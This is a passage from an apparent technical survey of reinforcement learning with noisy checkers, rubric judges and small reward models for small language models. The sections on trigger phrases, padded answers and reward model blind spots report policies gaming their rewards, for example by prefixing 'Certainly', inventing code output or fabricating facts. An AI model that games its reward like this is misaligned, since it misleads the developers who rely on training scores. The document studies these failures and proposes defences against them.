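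The problems should be ones that the teacher usually solves and the student does not. Verma tested on-policy distillation on a 14-billion-parameter model that was already close to its teacher on GSM8K. Accuracy was 90.5% with distillation and 89.5% without it, a difference of two answers in 200. L20-Edu-135M scores 1.82%, so it has far more room to improve. It uses SmolLM2-135M's tokenizer, so a larger SmolLM2 model would be a natural teacher for another attempt.

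## Checkers that make mistakes

Checker errors matter most when correct answers are rare. L20-Edu-135M solves 1.82% of GSM8K problems. If a checker accepted 5% of the model's wrong answers, nearly three quarters of the rewarded responses would be wrong. For a model that solves half of the problems, the same checker would reward one wrong response for every twenty correct ones.

### How answer checkers and unit tests fail

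Answer checkers can reject a correct answer because it is written differently from the reference. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 when the reference is 1/3.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most errors of answer checkers are rejections of correct answers. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct (precision), but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers (recall). On general science questions, recall falls to between 35% and 58%. In one audit covered by the survey, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. The most common causes of these mistaken rejections were differences in language, formatting or notation.

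A checker's settings can greatly affect how many correct answers it accepts. Another audit rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms and passed them to four configurations of widely used checkers. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of the rewrites, and the most lenient accepted 95.2%. The audit also found that one checker accepted wrong answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

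Unit tests mostly err the other way, by accepting wrong programs. They check a program on only a few inputs, so one that fails on other inputs can still pass. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of Python problems, 80 times as many tests, measured pass rates fell by up to 19% to 29%. Language-model judges also tend to be too lenient. But tests can also be too strict. When a language model wrote replacement tests for one set of coding tasks, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the reference solution.

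### Why random errors shrink the learning signal

Let ρ<sub>+</sub> be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts, and ρ<sub>−</sub> the false-negative rate, the share of correct responses that it rejects. A correct response then earns 1 − ρ<sub>−</sub> on average and a wrong one earns ρ<sub>+</sub>. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ<sub>+</sub> − ρ<sub>−</sub>

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the average reward is ρ<sub>+</sub> + Jp. Subtracting this baseline, as Dr. GRPO does, gives average advantages of

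correct: (1 − ρ<sub>−</sub>) − (ρ<sub>+</sub> + Jp) = J(1 − p)

wrong: ρ<sub>+</sub> − (ρ<sub>+</sub> + Jp) = −Jp

A perfect checker would give correct responses an average advantage of 1 − p and wrong responses −p. Checker errors multiply both advantages by J. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. On a problem that the policy solves half the time, the average advantages shrink from +0.5 and −0.5 to +0.35 and −0.35. At J = 0 the checker provides no information, and when J is negative the checker favours wrong responses.

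Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which checker errors change too. Suppose 10% of responses to a problem are correct, and the checker accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of correct ones. These errors raise the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.44. In large groups, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses then falls to 47% of its error-free size, compared with 70% without the division.

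The formula assumes that errors depend only on whether a response is correct. A real checker's errors also depend on the problem, the tests and the format of the answer, so J is only an average, and it can change during training as the policy's responses change.

### Training with random errors

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that in a simplified model of GRPO, the policy improves if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, randomly flipping some of the unit tests' verdicts. They measured accuracy as the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs.

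| False positives | False negatives | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The untrained model scored 12.8%, so training at J = 0.7 still gained 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 with perfect verdicts. False positives do more harm than false negatives at the same J, and dividing by the standard deviation may explain why. If every problem had a success rate of 13%, the rewards would have a standard deviation of 0.19 with 70% false negatives and 0.44 with 70% false positives. In groups of eight, dividing by the smaller number leaves a signal about a quarter stronger.

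In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated even more noise. They trained it with PPO on mathematics problems, sampling four responses per problem and reversing the rewards of all four on a random share of the problems. With 40% of problems reversed (J = 0.2), the model still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without reversals. With 50% reversed, it learned nothing.

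But this model needed little correct feedback to improve. When Lv and colleagues rewarded only stock phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking any answers, its accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined as its responses grew too long. Llama-3.1-8B lacked this advantage, and its accuracy fell to zero when rewards were reversed on 30% of problems, although J was 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning. Other models may therefore fail at a noise level that a Qwen model tolerates.

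Plesner and colleagues found that flipping the rewards of individual responses did more harm than flipping those of whole groups, the opposite of what Lv and colleagues expected. With up to 15% of whole groups flipped, the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of an error-free run, while flipping 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This may be because flipping a whole group has no effect when all eight responses are wrong, since their rewards remain equal. Flipping 10% of responses individually rewards at least one wrong answer in 57% of such groups, and the update then reinforces it.

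Researchers still disagree about whether random errors only slow training or also lower its final accuracy. Rad and colleagues predict that, without a KL penalty, training reaches the same final accuracy for every positive J. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that errors lower the final accuracy when there is a penalty. By their formula, a model that starts at 10% accuracy and has a penalty weight of β = 1 settles at 45% with a perfect checker and at 31% with 20% false positives and 10% false negatives. At β = 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, it reaches almost 100% in both cases, so in theory a penalty of ordinary size should matter little.

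Experiments on small models are less encouraging. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that, in GRPO runs on GSM8K with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, using many more rollouts per prompt did not recover the accuracy lost to checker errors. Whether such errors only slow learning or also limit the accuracy a model can reach matters less on a limited budget, because a run that learns more slowly also has lower accuracy when the compute runs out.

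### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The policy can learn to cause systematic errors, which depend on some property of the response, but not random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error by building them into an otherwise perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four rollouts for each of 64 problems per step. The scores below are averages over 16 answers to each of 500 new problems.

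| Checker during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
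| Accepts any response that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The systematic rejections did almost no harm because the models learned to avoid the formula marker. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

Systematic false positives did much more damage. With "Certainly" as the trigger, the model put the word in front of mostly correct calculations. It then earned full reward whether or not the answer was right, so the reward no longer favored correct answers. With "python" as the trigger, the model wrote a short program and made up the output, because it couldn't run code. This way of answering was nearly always wrong, but training reinforced it along with the trigger.

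The error rate before training does not reveal this danger, because few responses contain the trigger then, so false positives are rare and J is close to 1. By the end of training, nearly every response contains it, so the checker accepts nearly everything and J is close to 0. A one-sided tolerance, which accepted answers slightly above the right one but not below it (or the reverse), also did worse than a two-sided tolerance, although it accepted fewer wrong answers.

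To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues measured how often each phrase appeared before training and how responses containing it scored on a perfect checker relative to their groups. They call the average advantage of these responses the conditional advantage. It was almost the same for "reason step by" (−0.13) and "let me verify" (−0.14), so responses with either phrase were worse than average. But "reason step by" occurred in 12.8% of responses, compared with 5.9% for "let me verify". Rewarding "reason step by" led the model to repeat its instructions endlessly, and its accuracy fell to 2%. Rewarding "let me verify" had little effect, and the model reached 89%. Across 51 such phrases, the common ones caused collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and held accuracy at a plateau if it was positive. A trigger doesn't affect a model that never produces it,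 which is why Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote "python", trained normally with that trigger.

A trigger also has to work reliably. When "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the trigger, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker. This is probably because a correct calculation always earns a reward, so once a model solves more than half of the problems, calculating earns more reward on average than a trigger that works half the time. Untrained Qwen was already close to that point, solving 53.3% of the problems when sampled at a lower temperature.

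These results come from one artificial task with planted errors, and real checkers may not have a trigger that works on every problem. Egashira and colleagues repeated the main runs with three seeds and found the same patterns.

### A test of leaky unit tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring checker errors. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per task. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the hypotheses, the number of runs and the criteria for success before the runs began.

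Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, with eight rollouts per group and no KL penalty. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, and five otherwise identical runs used only the extra tests. Zhang then scored all the models with the extra tests on 292 held-out tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+.

During training, the original tests rewarded about 59% of responses and the extra tests about 50%, a difference of 8.37 points. On the held-out tasks, the models trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than those trained with the extra tests. The upper confidence limit for this loss was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. This is encouraging for anyone who has only a few tests per task, but the gains from training were also small. Both groups of models improved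 by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and by about 1.7 on HumanEval+, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the benefit.

About 15% of the responses that the original tests rewarded failed the extra tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these and judged 47.6% to be wrong programs. Most of the others failed because of faulty extra tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention or time limits. The experiment therefore compared two imperfect checkers.

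The false positives did not spread as "python" had. They made up 14.5% of the rewarded responses in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained model already wrote much the same wrong programs, and a program that passes one task's weak tests is useless on the next task, so there was no general trick to learn. When a correct program and a wrong one in the same group both passed, they got the same reward, so the update did not favour either. All the reward went to wrong programs in only 11.9% of the groups that received any.

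Zhang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, and the average loss again stayed below the margin. In further runs of 800 steps, the share of groups that rewarded only wrong programs did not grow. There were too few Llama runs to rule out a rise of about four points. Larger models might find exploits that these could not, especially if they can change the tests.

### Testing and correcting a checker

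Each of these defences has evidence only for some kinds of error.

| Defence | Cost | Errors it was tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing the checker before training | Computation without a GPU | Planted bugs and a few open-source checkers |
| Auditing unit tests with sampled programs | 16 samples per task, plus repairs | Natural false positives in MBPP |
| Rechecking rejected answers with a small model | 6% more time per step | Natural false negatives in mathematics |
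| Correcting for known error rates | Labels or rechecks to estimate the rates | Random and format-dependent errors, reward models |
| Using a trusted checker on some steps | Trusted verdicts for 10% to 50% of steps | Planted triggers |

**Fuzzing** means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated responses with known verdicts, including some with contradictory answers, missing answer markers or the right number in the wrong place. A deliberately careless mathematics checker, which accepted the first number anywhere in the response, passed 83% of the wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and stricter number parsing reduced it to zero. For code, the effective fixes were ignoring printed text, which cut false positives from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests, which removed the rest.

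Ray planted these bugs, so the percentages don't show how common they are in practice. The test of math-verify, a popular open-source checker, is more informative. Math-verify accepted all 40 correct responses but also 10 of 60 wrong ones, all of which mentioned the right number without giving it as a proper final answer. A stricter checker rejected all 60 but could parse only 76% of the responses instead of 90%. Stricter checking can therefore reduce false positives but increase false negatives, so any test set should include correct answers in unusual formats.

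**Auditing unit tests** works in a similar way. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted which tasks would later produce false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests of the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the false positives. The audit needs a second, stricter set of tests, but a developer could write these by hand for a few suspicious tasks.

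**Rechecking** addresses the more common error of answer checkers, which is rejecting correct answers. TinyV, a method in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, sends only the rejected answers to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points. However, the small model can also accept wrong answers, and its false-positive rate is unreported. For a project that trains on mathematics, fixing the format rules first takes less compute and adds no new model for the policy to exploit.

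**Corrections** use the error rates themselves. Solving the formula for the average reward gives the corrected reward

r′ = (r − ρ<sub>+</sub>)/J

If the checker accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of correct ones, J is 0.7. An accepted response then gets a reward of 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. The average reward is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 for a correct response and 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0 for a wrong one. As J approaches zero, dividing by it amplifies the noise. GRPO's normalisation removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards in a group, which would cancel the correction, so the published methods apply their corrections after normalising.

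El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of reward models on labelled examples, and correcting for them raised scores by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. Cai, Wang and colleagues also tested a version that needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimated by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small model. With real checkers, their corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points. Egashira and colleagues consider this kind of correction effectively a change in the learning rate, so a developer should tune the learning rate before adding one. In another study in the survey, the correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the reference answers were themselves wrong and matched the model's usual mistakes. Nobody has tested this kind of correction on false positives that the policy can trigger.

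**A trusted checker** on some steps is the only one of these defences that Egashira and colleagues tried against such triggers. Using it on every tenth step turned the plateaus into slower learning. Training with the "python" trigger still collapsed at that frequency, and only using the trusted checker on every second step prevented this. If trusted verdicts are hard to obtain, they may be more useful for monitoring. Grading a few dozen rollouts by hand at each checkpoint would show whether the reward is rising while true accuracy stalls or falls, in time to stop the run.

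## Inexpensive judges and small reward models for open-ended answers

The reward for open-ended answers has to come from another model, because no program can check whether medical advice is complete or a short story is worth reading. This model can be a judge that follows written instructions or a reward model trained on preference pairs. Small versions of both take little compute to run, but their errors depend on what a response contains, so the policy can learn to trigger them, as it can with a badly written program checker.

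### Rubric rewards

A rubric splits the assessment of an answer into separate criteria, each with a weight. Positive weights reward what the answer should contain, and negative weights penalise what it should not. For each criterion j, the judge outputs v<sub>j</sub> = 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is

r = (w<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>k</sub>v<sub>k</sub>) / W<sub>+</sub>

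where W<sub>+</sub> is the sum of the positive weights, so the highest possible reward is 1.

Suppose a question about chest pain has three criteria: +5 for advising emergency care, +3 for asking about other symptoms, and −4 for recommending a drug without naming its risks. An answer's points are divided by 8, the sum of the positive weights. An answer that meets only the first two criteria scores 8/8 = 1, one that meets only the first and third scores (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125, and one that meets only the third scores −4/8 = −0.5.

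A judge's errors affect training only if they change the relative rewards of answers to the same prompt. If none of eight rollouts asks about other symptoms but the judge marks that criterion as met in all of them, every reward rises by 3/8 = 0.375. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so these eight errors have no effect. If the judge overlooks the drug recommendation in one rollout, only that rollout's reward rises, by 0.5, which can turn its advantage from negative to positive. A judge's overall error rate is therefore an imperfect guide to how useful it is for training.

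### Twelve judges at very different prices

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested how good a judge has to be. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 3,600 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with ready-made rubrics. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 225 legal and 269 financial tasks from a similar benchmark, PRBench. They screened 52 candidate judges and chose 12 to use in training. All runs used GRPO without a KL penalty, with 120 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. The medical runs lasted about 100 steps, and the legal and financial runs about 50.

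Three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then graded the finished policies on held-out tasks, and the average of their grades is the gold reward. These models graded one criterion per call, whereas the training judges graded up to three per call and reasoned less. The last column of the table below is each price multiplied by the 96,000 rollouts in a 100-step run.

| Judge | Calls per task | Tokens per task | Price per 1,000 tasks | Price for 96,000 rollouts |
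|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.6 | 21,321 | $133.20 | $12,787 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.6 | 17,093 | $99.70 | $9,571 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.3 | 5,498 | $0.77 | $74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.3 | 5,514 | $0.45 | $43 |
| GPT oss 20B | 4.3 | 6,157 | $0.08 | $8 |

Opus 4.6 uses about four times as many tokens as Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, but costs 296 times as much, so most of the saving comes from Gemma's lower price per token. Gemma can also run on a rented H100 GPU, where it takes about half a second per answer, or 14 hours for the whole run. At roughly $3 an hour, the H100 price in Chung and Du's comparison, the run again costs about $40.

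The 8-billion-parameter model scored an average of 0.010 lower with Gemma 4 26B as the judge than with the best judge tested, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. The average covers all three fields, two sets of test tasks per field and the three frontier judges. Gemma delivered 95% of the available improvement and cut grading costs by 98.8% compared with the frontier judges.

An even cheaper rule picks the least expensive judge that agrees with a frontier judge on at least 80% of criteria. It saved 99.7%, but the average gap grew to 0.027. On the medical test that mixes hard and ordinary tasks, the gap was 0.062, and the policy achieved less than half of the available improvement. Always picking the cheapest judge gave an average gap of 0.028, so the 80% threshold hardly helped.

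The next table shows scores on the hard medical tasks for a selection of the judges.

| Judge during training | Agreement with frontier judges | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
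| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Agreement with frontier judges is enough to identify a very poor judge such as LFM2 24B, but it doesn't rank the others well by their usefulness for training. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the frontier judges almost equally often, yet training with one produced the best policies and training with the other made all three models worse. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) likewise concludes that a judge's accuracy does not always match its usefulness in training.

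The gap of 0.010 may not hold for a new project, because Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma 4 26B after the runs for having the best average result. They did not repeat runs with controlled seeds, and the medical tests have only 140 tasks, so differences of one or two hundredths may be noise. The gold reward is also uncertain, since the three frontier judges were unanimous on only 81.5% of criteria in a separate check.

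The team did not train a policy with a frontier judge because the grading would have cost too much. The 98.8% saving therefore compares only prices, and it is unknown what score a policy would have reached if the team had spent the extra $12,700. *QUBRIC* (2026) provides some evidence from another rubric experiment on how much a stronger judge helps. With the questions, rubrics and starting policy held fixed, a judge with 32 billion parameters was competitive with one of 235 billion and with a frontier commercial model. The commercial judge, a version of Claude Sonnet, rewarded longer answers, and more of the policy's answers then hit the length limit.

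In the judge-price experiment, answers in law and finance also grew longer, from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, whichever judge supplied the reward. By the end of training, the 5,000-token limit cut off between 35% and 96% of them. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a preference for long answers that the training judges share with the frontier judges.

### Weak judges and self-judging

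As a judge, LFM2 24B was right only slightly more than half the time. The 8-billion-parameter policy still improved with it, from 0.16 to 0.21, but the two smaller policies got worse. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's average response shrank from 808 tokens to about one within 40 steps. When verdicts barely depend on the answer, a full response receives little more reward than an empty one, and there was no KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

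Small policies seem to need better judges than large ones. On the mixed medical test, only three of the 11 judges with complete runs raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model above its starting score of 0.29, and the best result was 0.33. The starting score is puzzling, however. Together with the scores on hard tasks, it implies that training with Gemma 4 26B lowered the score on ordinary tasks from 0.42 to 0.35 but more than tripled it on hard ones, even though the training set contained only ordinary tasks. The test has just 40 ordinary tasks, so noise may partly explain this.

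In this experiment, the score on hard tasks halved, from 0.16 to 0.08, when Qwen3 8B judged its own answers during training, a setup that avoids the need for a second model. Favouritism towards its own answers cannot fully explain the drop, because the same judge also harmed the 4- and 1.7-billion-parameter policies. In the screening, Qwen3 8B returned no verdict on 8.2% of criteria, more than any other judge that Plesner and colleagues chose for training. They consider the cause of the drop unresolved.

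Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, found that self-judging helped a little at first. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for a human expert who scores each story out of 100. Training directly on the expert's scores raised the average by 39 points. When an untrained Qwen3-8B was the judge, with the same grading instructions, the expert's average score rose by about 3 points, or 8% of that gain, before it began to fall. Ye and Benton kept the best checkpoint, whereas Plesner and colleagues scored the model at the end of the run, which may explain why only Plesner and colleagues' model ended below its starting score.

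### Answers that satisfy the judge without being good

Stock phrases, repetition and a show of thoroughness can lead a judge to approve an answer, even though they add little or no content. Once the policy learns to use them, the reward rises while the answers get worse.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes a policy that learned to exploit its judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The policy wrote very long replies, confirmed details that nobody had questioned, asked needless questions and copied earlier turns word for word. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these behaviors, but the length reward led to new ones. Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to exploit, but it was too expensive to use in training.

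Small judges may do better if they reason before giving a verdict. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies eventually earned nearly the maximum reward from every kind of training judge. When the judges did not reason, scores from a larger gold judge revealed severe reward hacking. With reasoning judges built from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The late jump may not reflect better answers, because some answers may fool both the small judge and the gold judge. Plesner and colleagues cite the same experiments as evidence that trained policies can exploit judges' biases. Reading a sample of the highest-scoring answers is a simple way to check.

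Reasoning makes each verdict slower. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives Qwen3-1.7B a probe, a small classifier that reads a verdict from the model's internal states. Used as the reward, this judge trained a better policy than an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes out its verdicts, and it needed far less time. The comparison covers one family of policies and one kind of rubric, so it is too early to prefer probes in general.

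### How a small reward model learns, and why it fails

A reward model usually has a new final layer that turns its internal state into one score, r(x, y), for the whole response. It trains on preference pairs with the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y<sub>c</sub>) − r(x, y<sub>r</sub>))

DPO derives its loss from this one, which differs in using an explicit reward. If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, σ(0.8) is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37.

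The loss trains the model to identify the better response, but not to measure how much better it is. The loss is 0.007 when the better response scores 5 points higher and 0.00005 when it scores 10 points higher, so it barely penalises a model that greatly exaggerates a small advantage. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues point out in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) that errors in the size of the reward can grow without limit even if training minimises the loss perfectly.

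These errors matter because the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the small model's score is the gold reward plus an error, the factor becomes exp(gold/β) · exp(error/β), so the error's influence grows exponentially as the error gets larger or the penalty gets weaker.

Suppose a policy writes ordinary answers 89% of the time, good ones 10% and padded ones 1%, and their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −1 respectively. The small reward model scores ordinary and good answers correctly but gives padded answers a 2 instead of −1.

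| Penalty weight β | Good answers | Padded answers | Small model's score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 22% | 6% | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 25% | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 15% | 82% | 1.80 | −0.67 |

At first, the good answers gain most because they are more common. As the penalty weakens, the padded answers displace them, and the small model's score rises throughout. A long training run can pass through the same stages. In a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, summarised in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward at first grew with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and then declined. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates a small example in which the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40, but also one in which the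 overrated answer is already common and the true reward falls from the start.

### Experiments with 1 to 3 billion parameters

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ono, Ackermann and colleagues started each reward model from the same base model as its policy and trained it on pairs labelled by a gold model. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the two smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the others. The table gives the share of responses that the gold model preferred to a human-written one.

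| Policy | Task | SFT | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Summaries | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Summaries | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Summaries | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Instructions | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning with Dr. GRPO worked well for most of the summaries but left both instruction-following models worse than SFT. With Pythia 1B, the gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats and then collapsed, while the small reward model's score kept rising. The reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards chance (50%).

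SignCert-PO, the remedy that Ono and colleagues propose, gives less weight to responses whose advantage could easily have the opposite sign. The reward model computes a score from an internal vector h by multiplying it by a weight vector. For a response with advantage A, the smallest change to those weights that would flip the sign of A is

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where h̄ is the average of h over the group. The method multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Take ε = 0.2 and two responses at a distance of 1 from the average. An advantage of 0.5 shrinks to 0.3, while an advantage of 0.1 becomes −0.1, so the update makes that response less probable instead of more.

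This adds almost no time per step, but it does not replace the KL penalty. The gold reward still collapsed when the penalty weight was only 0.001. Ono and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its gold win rate, so a project needs some trusted scores to tune the method. The advantage was largest with the fewest preference pairs they tried, but that was still 116,000.

A common alternative is to combine several reward models. On Pythia 1B, an ensemble of three smaller reward models reached 6.1%, well below SFT. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging reward models removes their independent errors but not the errors they share. Reward models built from the same base model are likely to share many errors.

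The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of preference pairs it ranks correctly, but accuracy is a weak guide to how much a policy will improve. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models. The correlation between accuracy and the rise in gold reward was below 0.4, and sometimes negative. Errors on responses that the policy rarely writes, or that score below its average, have little effect. Rating a common but mediocre answer too low can even help, because the policy might otherwise settle on it. A version of accuracy that does not penalize errors on below-average responses usually predicted results better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

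Ye and Benton suggest a more direct check, in which a trusted judge and the small one both score several answers per prompt and the developer correlates the two sets of advantages. To a first approximation, one training step changes the trusted reward in proportion to the average product of the two advantages, so a negative correlation suggests that training on the small judge's scores will lower the trusted reward. They needed about 1,000 answers for a clear estimate. A positive correlation did not always lead to improvement, and the correlation fell during training.

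### What policies learn from a reward model's blind spots

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies based on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B with reward models built from the same two base models. They ran each of the four combinations of policy and reward model for 600 steps with a KL penalty and three random seeds. Both reward models ranked about 80% of held-out pairs correctly. The gold reward was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models.

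To measure how much of a gain is unearned, Wang and colleagues calculate

unbacked share = 1 − (rise in gold reward) / (rise in small model's score)

with both rises in standard deviations. If the small model's score rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, the unbacked share is 40%. It was 41% and 43% for the Qwen policies and 61% and 66% for the Llama policies.

The gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. But Ono and colleagues also used a penalty, and their Pythia model collapsed during a 2,000-step run. Wang and colleagues' model might also have done worse in a longer run.

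Although the two reward models had nearly equal accuracy and neither could recognise a false statement, they led to opposite faults. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to answers with confident details. When Wang and colleagues asked policies trained with it about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, companies and other things, the policies invented facts in 97% to 100% of cases. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that explained how to look something up. The Llama policy trained with it left 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, and its share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%.

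More preference data reduced the problem. Wang and colleagues tested this without training the policy further, by sampling 64 responses per prompt and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. The unbacked share was 42% with reward models trained on 5,000 preference pairs, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. Building the reward model and the policy from the same base model made almost no difference, so a small project has little reason to avoid doing so.

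### Refreshing a judge with a little expert feedback

Even a good reward model loses accuracy as the policy's responses become less like those the reward model was trained on. In the story-writing experiment, Ye and Benton therefore updated the judge during training. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a detailed review and a score for each story in a sample, and they trained the judge, Qwen3-8B, to reproduce them. They then trained the policy with this judge for 500 or 800 steps, had Opus review new stories, and trained the judge on those reviews too.

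| How the judge learned | Expert reviews | Share of the 39-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten rubrics in the prompt | about 3,000 | up to 35% |
| Fine-tuning, smallest version | 3,000 at first, 1,500 per update | about 80% |
| Fine-tuning, medium version | 9,000 at first, 4,500 per update | about 80% |
| Fine-tuning, largest version | 20,000 at first, 10,000 per update | 100% |

The smallest version needed as few as one-twentieth of the expert reviews required for direct training on the expert's scores, and the largest needed about a third. Revising the rubrics helped the first time, but later revisions added little.

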